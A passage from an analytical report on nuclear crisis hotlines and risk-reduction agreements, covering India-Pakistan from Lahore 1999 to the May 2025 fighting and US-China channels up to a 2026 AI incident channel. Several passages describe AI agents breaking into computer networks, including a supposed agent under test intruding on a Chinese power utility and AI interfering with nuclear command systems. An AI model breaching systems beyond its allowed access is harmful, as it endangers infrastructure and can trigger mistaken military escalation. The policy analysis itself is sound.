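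There is no obvious sign that the military hotline led to the 1988 agreement. The agreement used different officials and dealt with a different danger, so the two countries' shared fear of war explains both measures better than the hotline leading to the agreement does.

### The Lahore memorandum

In February 1999, nine months after the nuclear tests, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took a bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. Their foreign secretaries, the top civil servants in each foreign ministry, signed a memorandum with eight promises. Experts were to settle the technical details by mid-1999. But the Kargil war began in May, and most of the work waited until a peace process started in 2004. The table follows the text in NTI's *Lahore Declaration* (1999).

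| Promise at Lahore | What followed |
|---|---|
| Consult on security concepts and nuclear doctrines | Expert talks from 2004, but no lasting forum |
| Give notice of ballistic-missile tests and sign an agreement on this | Agreement of October 2005 |
| Guard against nuclear accidents and report dangerous incidents | Agreement of February 2007 |
| Keep to each country's own moratorium on nuclear tests | Neither has tested since 1998; each may still withdraw |
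| Sign an agreement on preventing incidents at sea | Never concluded |
| Review existing measures regularly and set up bodies to monitor them where needed | Reviews during the peace process, but no standing body |
| Improve communication links, including the DGMO hotline | Decisions in 2004 and 2005 to upgrade it and add a foreign-secretary hotline |
| Consult on disarmament issues under negotiation in wider forums | No standing arrangement |

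The unfulfilled promise about incidents at sea mattered in September 2026, when a Pakistani warship collided with an Indian one in the north Arabian Sea. India accused the Pakistani crew of closing in at high speed and breaching Article 10 of a 1991 agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). That agreement mainly covers advance notice of military exercises, but it also requires warships to stay at least three nautical miles apart. This rule is clearer than anything in the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972. But India and Pakistan never adopted the 1972 agreement's detailed rules on manoeuvres or its annual meetings of naval officers, where the two navies could have discussed the collision in private.

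### From Lahore to the agreements of 2005 and 2007

In June 2004 the two governments decided to set up a hotline between their foreign secretaries to reduce the risk of misunderstandings on nuclear matters. It would give diplomats their own line alongside the military's DGMO hotline. Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005) reported that the new line was still not open in August 2005, when officials set a new target of September and promised to improve the DGMO hotline by then too.

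The same August talks produced the text of the agreement on missile tests. India's Ministry of External Affairs told parliament that the delegations also discussed nuclear doctrines, another step promised at Lahore. The foreign secretaries signed the missile agreement in Islamabad on 3 October 2005. Its preamble refers to the Lahore memorandum.

The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires India and Pakistan to notify each other of surface-to-surface ballistic missile tests at least three days before the start of a five-day launch window. The US-Soviet agreement of 1988 requires only 24 hours' notice. The notice goes through the foreign ministries and embassies, and the testing country must also issue the usual public warnings to aircraft and ships.

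The notice contains less information than a US-Soviet one. The standard form gives the launch window but not the launch site or the impact area, and only declares that these and the missile's path comply with the agreement's distance rules. Launch sites must be at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control, and impact areas at least 75 kilometres. The missile may not cross the border, and its path must stay at least 40 kilometres from it. These rules are a small form of arms control because they limit how the two countries test their missiles. They also make a test look different from an attack, since a missile flying towards the border would already be breaking them.

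The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere under power. On 11 August 2005, five days after negotiators settled the text, Pakistan tested its first Babur cruise missile without telling India. The agreement also excludes air-defence missiles. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted that India tested two of these on the day of the signing.

Each side decides whether its own tests comply, and the two have disagreed about timing. After India tested its long-range Agni-5 missile in March 2024, Pakistan urged it to respect the notice period, according to the Indian exam-coaching firm Vajiram & Ravi. Pakistan had received a notice, so the dispute was over how the agreement worked and did not show that it had collapsed.

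Indian and Pakistani negotiators first discussed a draft agreement on nuclear accidents in April 2006, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Pakistan, India reduce risk of ‘accidental’ nuclear war* (2006), and their governments signed it on 21 February 2007. Much of the wording, including the articles on safeguards and misinterpretation, comes from the US-Soviet accidents agreement of 1971. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* (India's Ministry of External Affairs) also names the foreign-secretary and DGMO hotlines as the channels for urgent information, which gave the two lines a specific nuclear task.

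At Lahore, the governments promised to report any "accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident" that could lead to nuclear war. The 2007 agreement requires them to report only accidents relating to nuclear weapons. The negotiators also left out the article in the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on unidentified objects and interference with warning systems.

The 2007 agreement lasts for five years at a time, and both governments must agree to each extension. They extended it in 2012 and again in 2017, on Pakistan's proposal, until 2022. It is unclear whether they renewed it after that. The 2005 agreement also runs in five-year terms, and Pakistan was still invoking it in 2024.

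Lahore is good evidence that one agreement can shape later ones. Both later agreements cite it, and the negotiators of 2004 to 2007 could work from a list that their governments had already approved, despite the war in between. The two governments were willing to negotiate because relations had thawed in 2004, not because of Lahore. Relations worsened again after the Mumbai terrorist attacks of 2008, and India and Pakistan have not signed a new nuclear risk-reduction agreement since 2007.

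### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flying over northern India turned towards Pakistan and crossed the border. It came down near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50 p.m., seven minutes after Pakistan's air force first detected it over India. It had flown 124 kilometres inside Pakistan at about three times the speed of sound. The missile damaged property but killed nobody, and Pakistan's military said it was unarmed.

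India did not warn Pakistan during the flight, and press reports at the time said it did not use the DGMO hotline afterwards either. Pakistan's military made the incident public the next evening and asked India to explain. The Pakistani foreign ministry also summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad. India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch on 11 March, about two days after Pakistan's radar had detected the flight. In a press statement, the ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable.

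Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately and called for a joint investigation, which India refused. In August the Indian air force announced that the government had dismissed three officers after an inquiry found they had departed from standard procedures. Human error was a more troubling explanation than the first one, an equipment fault.

None of the agreements clearly required India to call. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and even including cruise missiles would not have helped, since nobody can give three days' notice of an accident. The 2007 agreement covers nuclear weapons, but India could say that a BrahMos with a conventional role was not one, and its 2017 extension had just run out. The broader wording from Lahore fits better, because a missile that a nuclear-armed neighbour cannot explain might well start a war.

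India could still have used the hotline without a legal duty to do so, as the two armies had for the stray helicopter in 2011. One difference is that India wanted its helicopter and crew back, whereas in 2022 a call would have gained it nothing tangible and meant admitting an embarrassing failure. The Indian services may also have been confused, since the air force had fired the missile but the army ran the hotline. If a rule had required an officer to report any unintended launch across the border, whatever the missile carried, no one senior would have had to decide whether to admit it.

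A call might not have arrived in time to influence a decision during the missile's seven-minute flight. It would have been more useful in the hours afterwards, when Pakistani commanders had to judge whether a second missile might follow. They held back without any explanation from India, but the two countries were not in serious fighting at the time. Three years later, when their armies were shooting at each other, a stray missile would have been much harder to recognise as an accident.

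### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The fighting that followed in May killed around 70 people. It was the first time since both countries became nuclear powers that they had launched missiles deep into each other's territory, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025). The main events involving the hotline, in Indian time, were as follows:

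- **7 May, 1:05 a.m.** India began 25 minutes of strikes on what it described as nine terrorist camps, firing 24 missiles.
- **7 May, 1:30 a.m.** India's DGMO, Rajiv Ghai, called his Pakistani counterpart, Kashif Abdullah, to tell him about the strikes, as Jacob (2025) reported in *How India, Pak Arrived At A Truce*.
- **10 May, early hours.** Pakistan launched a larger operation of its own.
- **10 May, 3:35 p.m.** After Abdullah had sent a hotline message asking to talk, the two men spoke and agreed to stop all firing on land, in the air and at sea.
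- **10 May, 5 p.m.** The ceasefire took effect. Within hours, India accused Pakistan of breaking it.
- **11 May.** Ghai sent a hotline message threatening a fierce response if the violations continued.
- **12 May.** The DGMOs spoke again and agreed to consider reducing troops near the border.

The first call did nothing to limit the fighting. Ghai said that Pakistan "brusquely turned down" his attempt to explain the strikes and told him to expect a severe response, according to the Free Press Journal's *Did attempt to communicate in immediate wake of Operation Sindoor*. India may have hoped that promptly explaining its limited aims would dissuade Pakistan from retaliating, but such an explanation carries little weight with a government whose territory has just been attacked.

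Warning Pakistan before the strikes would have been damaging militarily and politically. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi accused India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, of tipping off Pakistan. According to The Week's *Op Sindoor halted only after DGMO talks at Pak's request* (2025), Jaishankar told a parliamentary committee that the DGMO informed Pakistan only after the strikes. A channel that can carry advance notice of a missile test is therefore unlikely to carry advance notice of an attack, even a limited one.

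The call on 10 May was much more productive. A ceasefire followed in less than an hour and a half, because each man could pass orders directly to the forces fighting. According to Jacob, India had refused to use political or diplomatic channels and would deal with Pakistan only through the DGMOs. The foreign-secretary hotline, which the governments had planned for nuclear dangers, therefore had no visible part in their most serious crisis in decades.

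Governments still disagree about why the fighting stopped. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire on social media before either side did and said the United States had mediated it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he and Vice President JD Vance had spent two days in contact with leaders in both countries (OPB, 2025). The Indian government told parliament that no third party had intervened and that the DGMOs had reached the understanding "directly" (The Northlines, *Pak DGMO seeks ceasefire, Govt informs RS*). The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) concludes that the crisis ended with significant diplomatic engagement, mainly by the United States.

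These accounts are easier to reconcile than the governments suggest. American officials could have helped persuade Pakistan to ask for a ceasefire and India to accept one, while the DGMOs settled when and how it would start. The hotline also let India present the ceasefire as purely bilateral, which matters to India because it rejects outside mediation over Kashmir. But the hotline could not make either side want to stop. India's former chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, said in August 2026 that India had kept Pakistan waiting because it wanted to achieve its military aims first, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026).

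The fighting may also have strained the 1988 agreement. According to *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor*, a critical commentary by Sushant Singh in The Caravan, Chauhan blamed a strike on Pakistani nuclear infrastructure at Kirana Hills on the unpredictable performance of a particular weapon. India's air force had denied hitting the site in May 2025. The agreement prohibits actions aimed at damaging nuclear installations, so a weapon that went astray might not breach it, but Pakistan would have had no way of knowing at the time that the weapon had gone astray. India does not appear to have used the hotline to explain the strike, though crisis channels are meant for such messages.

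### Resilience or low cost

India and Pakistan exchanged facility lists in January 2026, less than eight months after the ceasefire. *Cooperative measures to support the Indo-Pak Agreement Reducing Risk from Accidents*, by Indian and Pakistani analysts, had already pointed to this durability, arguing that the 2007 agreement draws strength from earlier nuclear measures that "have stood the test of time".

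A sceptic would reply that the lists survive because exchanging them requires so little of either country. A diplomat hands over an envelope, the contents stay secret and neither country gives up a weapon. India's treatment of the Indus Waters Treaty supports this view. The 1960 treaty divides the rivers the two countries share, and Pakistan depends heavily on the water. It had lasted through several wars, but India suspended it after the Pahalgam attack to put pressure on Pakistan, while the exchange of lists continued. India said on 13 May 2025 that the treaty would stay suspended until Pakistan gave up supporting cross-border terrorism, according to The Federal's *‘Indus treaty in abeyance until…’*.

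India and Pakistan kept exchanging the lists in 2025, even though both governments were looking for ways to show anger and stopping would have been an easy one. They expelled diplomats and closed their airspace to each other's airlines, and Pakistan reserved the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. The exchange takes little effort, but its survival that year suggests that both governments also see some value in it, or at least some danger in being the one to stop.

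The DGMO hotline seems more resilient because the armies need it. Troops face each other along the Line of Control every day, and the weekly call helps officers deal with shooting and stray patrols. Because they used it regularly, both sides had a working line and knew whom to call in May 2025. The hotline has done little for wider relations. In October 2026 the two governments again summoned each other's senior diplomats, this time over a border incident, according to CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026). Pakistan accused Indian forces of killing two unarmed civilians, and India said those involved had crossed illegally.

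### Room for a clause on AI

None of these agreements mentions AI, and neither government appears to have proposed a clause on it to the other. The agreements would cover very little of what could go wrong with it. If warning software mistook a flock of drones for a missile attack, or a hacker fed it false data, neither country would have to tell the other. If faulty software launched a conventional missile, the two countries' obligations would be the same as in March 2022.

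The two governments could fill much of this gap by returning to what they promised at Lahore. A duty to use the DGMO hotline to report any unexplained or unauthorised launch would apply whether a maintenance crew or a program had caused it, and neither side would have to describe its software. They could also add the 1971 US-Soviet agreement's article on interference with warning systems, which is missing from their own agreements. The 2005 and 2007 agreements both provide for consultations on amendments, and those under the 2005 agreement are supposed to be annual. Officials would have to resume meeting before they could discuss either change.

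A limit on AI in nuclear forces would be harder to negotiate than a promise to report a stray missile, because India plans its forces with both Pakistan and China in mind and would probably refuse restrictions that did not also bind China.

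## The United States and China: from the 1998 hotline to the 2026 channel for AI incidents

China has never joined a treaty that limits its strategic nuclear forces, but its leaders have had a hotline to the White House since 1998, and its defence ministry has had one to the Pentagon since 2008. Two countries can therefore set up a crisis channel without an arms-control agreement. It is less clear whether a channel works as well without one, since Chinese leaders and officers have several times declined to take an American call.

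### Two telephone lines

President Clinton and the Chinese leader Jiang Zemin agreed on a leaders' hotline at their Washington summit in October 1997, and their foreign ministers signed the agreement the following April. Clinton soon used the line to discuss India's May 1998 nuclear tests with Jiang.

The United States and China made two other agreements in the same months. In January 1998 their defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular meetings on safety at sea. Unlike the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, it contained no rules for ships' captains. In June the two presidents announced that they would stop aiming strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Neither side could check that the other had kept this promise, and either could quickly reverse it.

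China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups in response. Both governments then wanted calmer relations, which is enough to explain all three agreements. None of the agreements reused an office or a text from another.

The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link in February 2008, and Defence Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April. In 2014 the governments reached understandings on reporting major military activities and on safe conduct when their ships and aircraft meet. In September 2015 they agreed on procedures for using the defence link in a crisis and promised another hotline for problems with each other's requests for help in cybercrime cases.

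By then Washington and Beijing had many direct lines, but none had the routine traffic of the US-Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. On the US-China defence link, officials usually arrange a call in advance and a minister or senior commander takes it. Each call therefore has some political significance, and a government can easily show displeasure by declining one.

### Calls that went unanswered

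An early failure came in May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing a targeting mistake. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week.

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on the island of Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. American officials tried for hours to reach someone in authority, but the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, did not get a meeting at the foreign ministry until about 12 hours after the collision. Diplomats in Beijing settled the matter with a carefully worded American letter of regret, and the leaders' hotline had no visible part in it.

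In February 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted across North America. China said it was a civilian research airship that had blown off course, while the United States said it was spying. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry later said it had refused the call because the United States, by attacking a civilian airship, had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks.

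Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, gives a different explanation. She argues that no Chinese official wants to talk to Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days or longer (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). The hierarchy also discourages junior officers from acting on their own. Chinese officials, who would prefer American surveillance flights near China's coast to stop, have also objected that crisis channels make the flights safer and so encourage more of them.

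Freeman's account fits 2001 better than 2023. After the collision, leaders in Beijing had to learn from their own armed forces what had happened and decide what to demand. In 2023, China's foreign ministry had published its explanation the day before the United States shot down the balloon, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had spoken to China's top diplomat, Wang Yi. Beijing already had a position and a working diplomatic channel, so Wei's refusal looks more like a protest than a delay. Six months earlier, China had cancelled several sets of military talks in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

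The design of any new channel should depend on why Chinese officers stay silent. If they lack permission to reply, Beijing could authorise certain messages in advance, starting with a simple acknowledgement. That would achieve little if the leadership were refusing calls on purpose.

Chinese commanders have answered calls when they wanted reassurance. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021. American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a US attack during the turmoil around the presidential election, and Milley told Li that none was coming. Like Johnson's 1967 hotline message about the *Liberty*, the calls were meant to reassure the other side.

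Other countries have also stayed silent, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and India's stray missile of 2022 showed. But when China suspended military contacts in 2022, the United States and China had no daily exchange to fall back on like the one between the US and Russian centres.

Treaties are one source of regular traffic on a hotline, but the Indian and Pakistani armies hold a weekly call without a treaty requiring it. A channel seems to need a routine use more than it needs a treaty, and the United States and China have never had a routine use for their defence link.

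The two governments may try again to improve their military crisis communications. On 26 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China's foreign ministry said they would sign a memorandum on the subject, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' personal relations. The memorandum will be an improvement if officers below the rank of minister get permission to answer calls.

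### Notices of missile tests

China has accepted a duty to give notice of missile launches to Russia, but not to the United States. In October 2009, China and Russia agreed to tell each other in advance about launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. The agreement ran for ten years, and their defence ministers extended it for another ten in December 2020.

China signed without any treaty limiting its strategic forces, which weakens the argument that launch notices have to wait for one. However, Russia and China already had some arms-control agreements. In 1996 and 1997, they and three Central Asian states had agreed on military transparency and on limits to conventional forces near their shared borders. Russia had also been exchanging launch notices with the United States for two decades and could adapt that practice. Neither precedent would have helped much if relations between Moscow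 and Beijing had been poor.

The United States and China have no agreement to notify each other of ballistic-missile launches. In September 2015, when the two governments were extending their understanding on major military activities, the United States said its priority was a mechanism for reporting such launches, but China did not agree to one. US officials raised launch notices again at arms-control talks in November 2023, and in July 2024 China suspended those talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. China also has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement under which more than 140 states promise to announce their missile and space launches.

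Beijing has reasons for its reluctance. Its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, so it relies more on secrecy to protect its missiles. It may also expect that a first technical agreement would lead to pressure for a second one limiting the number of weapons. Western advocates present this kind of spillover as a benefit of small agreements, but for Beijing it would be a reason to refuse them.

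On 25 September 2024, two months after it suspended the talks, China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. It gave the United States some notice. The Pentagon welcomed this and said it would like a regular arrangement for such notice. Japan said China had not told it about the missile.

A voluntary notice of this kind helps on the day of the launch, because officers watching for missiles know what to expect. It is much less useful over time, because the sender chooses whom to tell, how early and in how much detail, and may choose differently for the next test. Under the US-Soviet agreement of 1988, an unannounced long-range launch is either a breach or a possible attack, so the lack of a notice is a reason for concern. American officers can't conclude the same about an unannounced Chinese launch, since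 China has never promised to announce all its launches.

Launch notices are also among the simplest safeguards against faulty warning software. If a program classifies a Chinese test as an attack, an officer who was notified of the test has an independent reason to doubt the warning. Neither country has to reveal anything about its software to exchange these notices.

### How trade negotiators came to discuss AI

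American and Chinese officials held one round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not establish a regular series. Two years later, when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. (CISS is the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing.)

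At the same summit, the two sides promised "strategic stability" but understood it differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that Washington presented the promise as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. Washington and Moscow had differed in much the same way.

When news of the planned AI talks appeared in July, some Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the technological race, according to Asia Times (2026). China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South.

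Events that summer gave both governments a more immediate reason to talk. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes steady news reports from July onwards of advanced AI models breaching computer systems. Some breaches became public only months after they happened.

The two countries discussed the details at trade talks in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent compared it to transparency in other cross-border activity. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic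 and trade mechanism.

Using the trade talks had practical advantages. This was the eighth round, the two men knew each other, and their earlier tariff agreements had given both governments a reason to keep meeting. The defence ministries had no such record. Private companies also own the most advanced AI models, so an economic ministry is a more natural choice for AI than for missiles.

The arrangement has two drawbacks for reducing nuclear risk: neither negotiator is responsible for nuclear forces or military networks, and their delegations were discussing tariffs. The SALT delegations of 1971, by contrast, were already discussing missiles and warning systems when they drafted the accidents agreement. Baptista and Chen note that China's foreign ministry does have an arms-control department, whose formal duties include AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States divides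 the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

The other drawback is that the AI dialogue is tied to the economic talks. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 and that the two governments still disagree about American controls on AI chips. If the truce collapses, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue along with the rest of the economic talks, much as it suspended arms-control talks over Taiwan. A channel for emergencies needs protection from such suspensions, which the US-Russian centres have because they were set up under their own agreement.

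### Two announcements of one agreement

Each government published its own text at the end of Xi's visit, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two texts have almost the same structure, which suggests that officials had agreed on the substance line by line.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
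| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence." According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) presented it as a term that both leaders had agreed to use. Chinese official texts, such as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), kept calling the technology AI.

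This is probably only a difference in wording, since the Trump administration uses the new term, "superintelligence" (SI), for AI in general. But researchers have long used it only for systems far more capable than any human. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover a simple program that mistook reflected sunlight for a missile, although such a program could be extremely dangerous. Officials could resolve the ambiguity by defining the term in one sentence. The unsettled meaning of "cybersecurity" caused similar trouble for the US-Russian link in 2016.

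The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting included more general principles. Lonergan quotes its statements that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that the technology "must be kept under human control". She also points out that Beijing sees AI as a matter of regime and party security as well as international security. Chinese officials might therefore treat a foreign model's spread of forbidden political material as a serious incident, a view Washington would be very unlikely to accept.

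The Americans put more emphasis on the dialogue's limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards that might cause the United States to lose its lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A channel for messages fits this position because it does not slow anyone's research. The same caution will make it harder to follow the channel with anything more restrictive.

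### The November meeting

Trump and Xi next met on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models and set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

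The public results were more limited. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for overall relations, but not the incident channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same day as the meeting.

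Bessent gave a more specific account on American television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account goes further than the Chinese text, which says that Xi urged human control, not that both presidents agreed to it, and does not mention military operations. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

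The promised November exchange took place if the leaders' own meeting counts as one. Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, and Bessent had described their meeting as part of the dialogue. But by early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session between officials or experts, the exchange of testing methods, or the opening of the channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

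The process is vulnerable to disputes over chips. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to AsiaOne. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. China did not cancel the meeting, which is mildly encouraging, though it also had a trade truce to protect.

### What the governments have not settled

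The published texts do not specify most of the channel's design. The table compares the announcement with the arrangements that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers use for missile notices.

| Design question | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | AI channel as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | The State Department and the Russian Ministry of Defence, around the clock | Not announced |
| What calls for a message? | Events listed in each agreement | "Incidents", without a definition |
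| What must a message contain? | Details set by an agreed format | Not announced |
| Who holds the facts? | The government that owns the missile | Often a private company |
| Can the other side check? | Often, by satellite or radar | Only in part |

Staffing may be the most important gap. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would work on the channel or what should happen after an alert. If the Treasury and the Chinese commerce ministry run it, an urgent message about a military network would have to pass between departments in each government. Norway's 1995 rocket notice got lost this way. If the armed forces run it, they are less likely to hear from a software company in time.

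The threshold for reporting is equally vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what kind of notice each side would give. The original American proposal covered incidents that amount to national security threats, which leaves each government to decide which incidents qualify. A low threshold would overwhelm staff with reports of ordinary software faults, while a high one would leave the line unused for years and the staff at each end without practice.

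According to EconoTimes, Bessent has said each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. This is closer to the 1971 accidents agreement, under which the owner of a weapon reports what has gone wrong, than to the 2013 US-Russian cyber link, which mainly lets a victim ask questions. The channel will need to carry both warnings and questions, because an owner may not know that its software has entered a foreign network, and a victim may not know whose software it is.

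Suppose an AI agent under test at an American company breaks into the network of a Chinese power utility. The company has to notice the intrusion and then report it to the U.S. government. Before anyone can send China a message, U.S. officials must decide whether the intrusion is serious and whether they are willing to admit it. Chinese officials must then decide whether to believe that it was an accident. Each step could take hours, and the first two depend on a private firm.

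Neither government has said whether the recipient of a message must respond. A duty to give a full answer would be unrealistic, because the recipient may not have the facts and may not want to share them. A duty to acknowledge a message within, say, an hour would be much easier to accept. It would also address the part of the problem that Freeman describes, since a Chinese duty officer could confirm receipt without committing the leadership to a position. The leadership could still punish Washington by staying silent, but it would have to break a specific promise to do so.

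### The case for copying the nuclear centres, and its limits

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a better model for the channel than the Cold War hotline, to which several commentators compared it after the announcement. A leaders' line suits rare emergencies, but AI incidents are likely to be more frequent and more technical, and most will not warrant a president's attention.

Al-Sayed sees merit in the centres' short, formatted messages. To agree on a form, the two governments would have to decide what an incident is, which facts matter and who collects them. She thinks these decisions could lead to wider rules on AI. She is particularly worried about AI agents that break into military networks used for both conventional and nuclear forces. The 2022 US nuclear policy review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, so a quick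 explanation of an accidental intrusion could be very valuable.

Al-Sayed mainly objects that the centres report what governments themselves have done. A defence ministry knows when it will test a missile, but the American government has only limited powers over AI companies. It encourages them to submit new models for examination but does not compel them, and some recent intrusions became known only because companies reported them. She concludes that following the centres' model is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies and hold them responsible for failures.

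The channel has some uses that don't depend on private companies, so calling it "pointless" goes too far. Without any new law, a government can ask about foreign software it finds in its power grid or give advance notice of a military exercise involving AI. But the objection is sound for the warnings that Bessent described, because Washington can't promptly report an accident that a company has not told it about. A domestic rule requiring companies to report serious incidents within hours would probably improve the channel more than better equipment would.

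Lonergan focuses more on the channel's potential as a confidence-building measure. Washington and Beijing both see AI as a source of military advantage, and both fear that it could contribute to a mistaken war. Talks limited to the danger of accidents require few concessions from either side, but they also leave in place the rivalry that would make it hard for each side to believe that an incident was an accident.

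The greatest difference from 1987 is that the US-Soviet centres had routine treaty messages to send almost from the start. An AI channel used only for emergencies would resemble the US-China defence link, on which calls have gone unanswered. The two governments could avoid this by sending regular messages from the beginning, such as daily tests, notices of large exercises with autonomous systems, and warnings about newly discovered flaws in widely used software. The channel could also carry launch notices, if China ever agreed to send them.

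### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit, two participants in an unofficial dialogue published proposals for both governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's security centre have convened the dialogue since 2019, and its work helps inform official talks. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, report that its members worried about an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which would leave the country under attack minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference.

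Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed protecting energy, finance and healthcare networks.

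These rules restrict who may order an attack but do not forbid the attack itself. The victim usually could not tell from the intrusion whether a person had approved it, so neither government could easily catch the other breaking the promise. Still, a state that accepted Sisson's rule could not excuse an attack by saying that its software was free to choose the target, and its own commanders would have a reason to keep such software away from nuclear networks. A ban on any cyberattack against nuclear command would be clearer, but both countries may want to keep the option of such attacks.

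Jiang also proposed a military hotline specifically for AI incidents. In his example, one country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, and another country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. Over the hotline, the first government could explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

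"Still under investigation" is the most practical of these messages, because an officer can send it before anyone knows the facts. It is also the easiest to abuse, since a real attacker could use it to gain time. The message would be more convincing if the sender also did something the other side could observe, such as shutting down the software or disconnecting the servers it was using. No telephone line will keep up with programs that react to each other in seconds, but the hotline would be useful afterwards, when commanders are deciding whether to respond with other weapons.

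A military line would complement the economic channel announced that month. The planned memorandum on military crisis communications is an obvious place to establish it. Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals. Chinese diplomats have said that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control, but they also argue that safety must not become a pretext for restricting technology exports to China.

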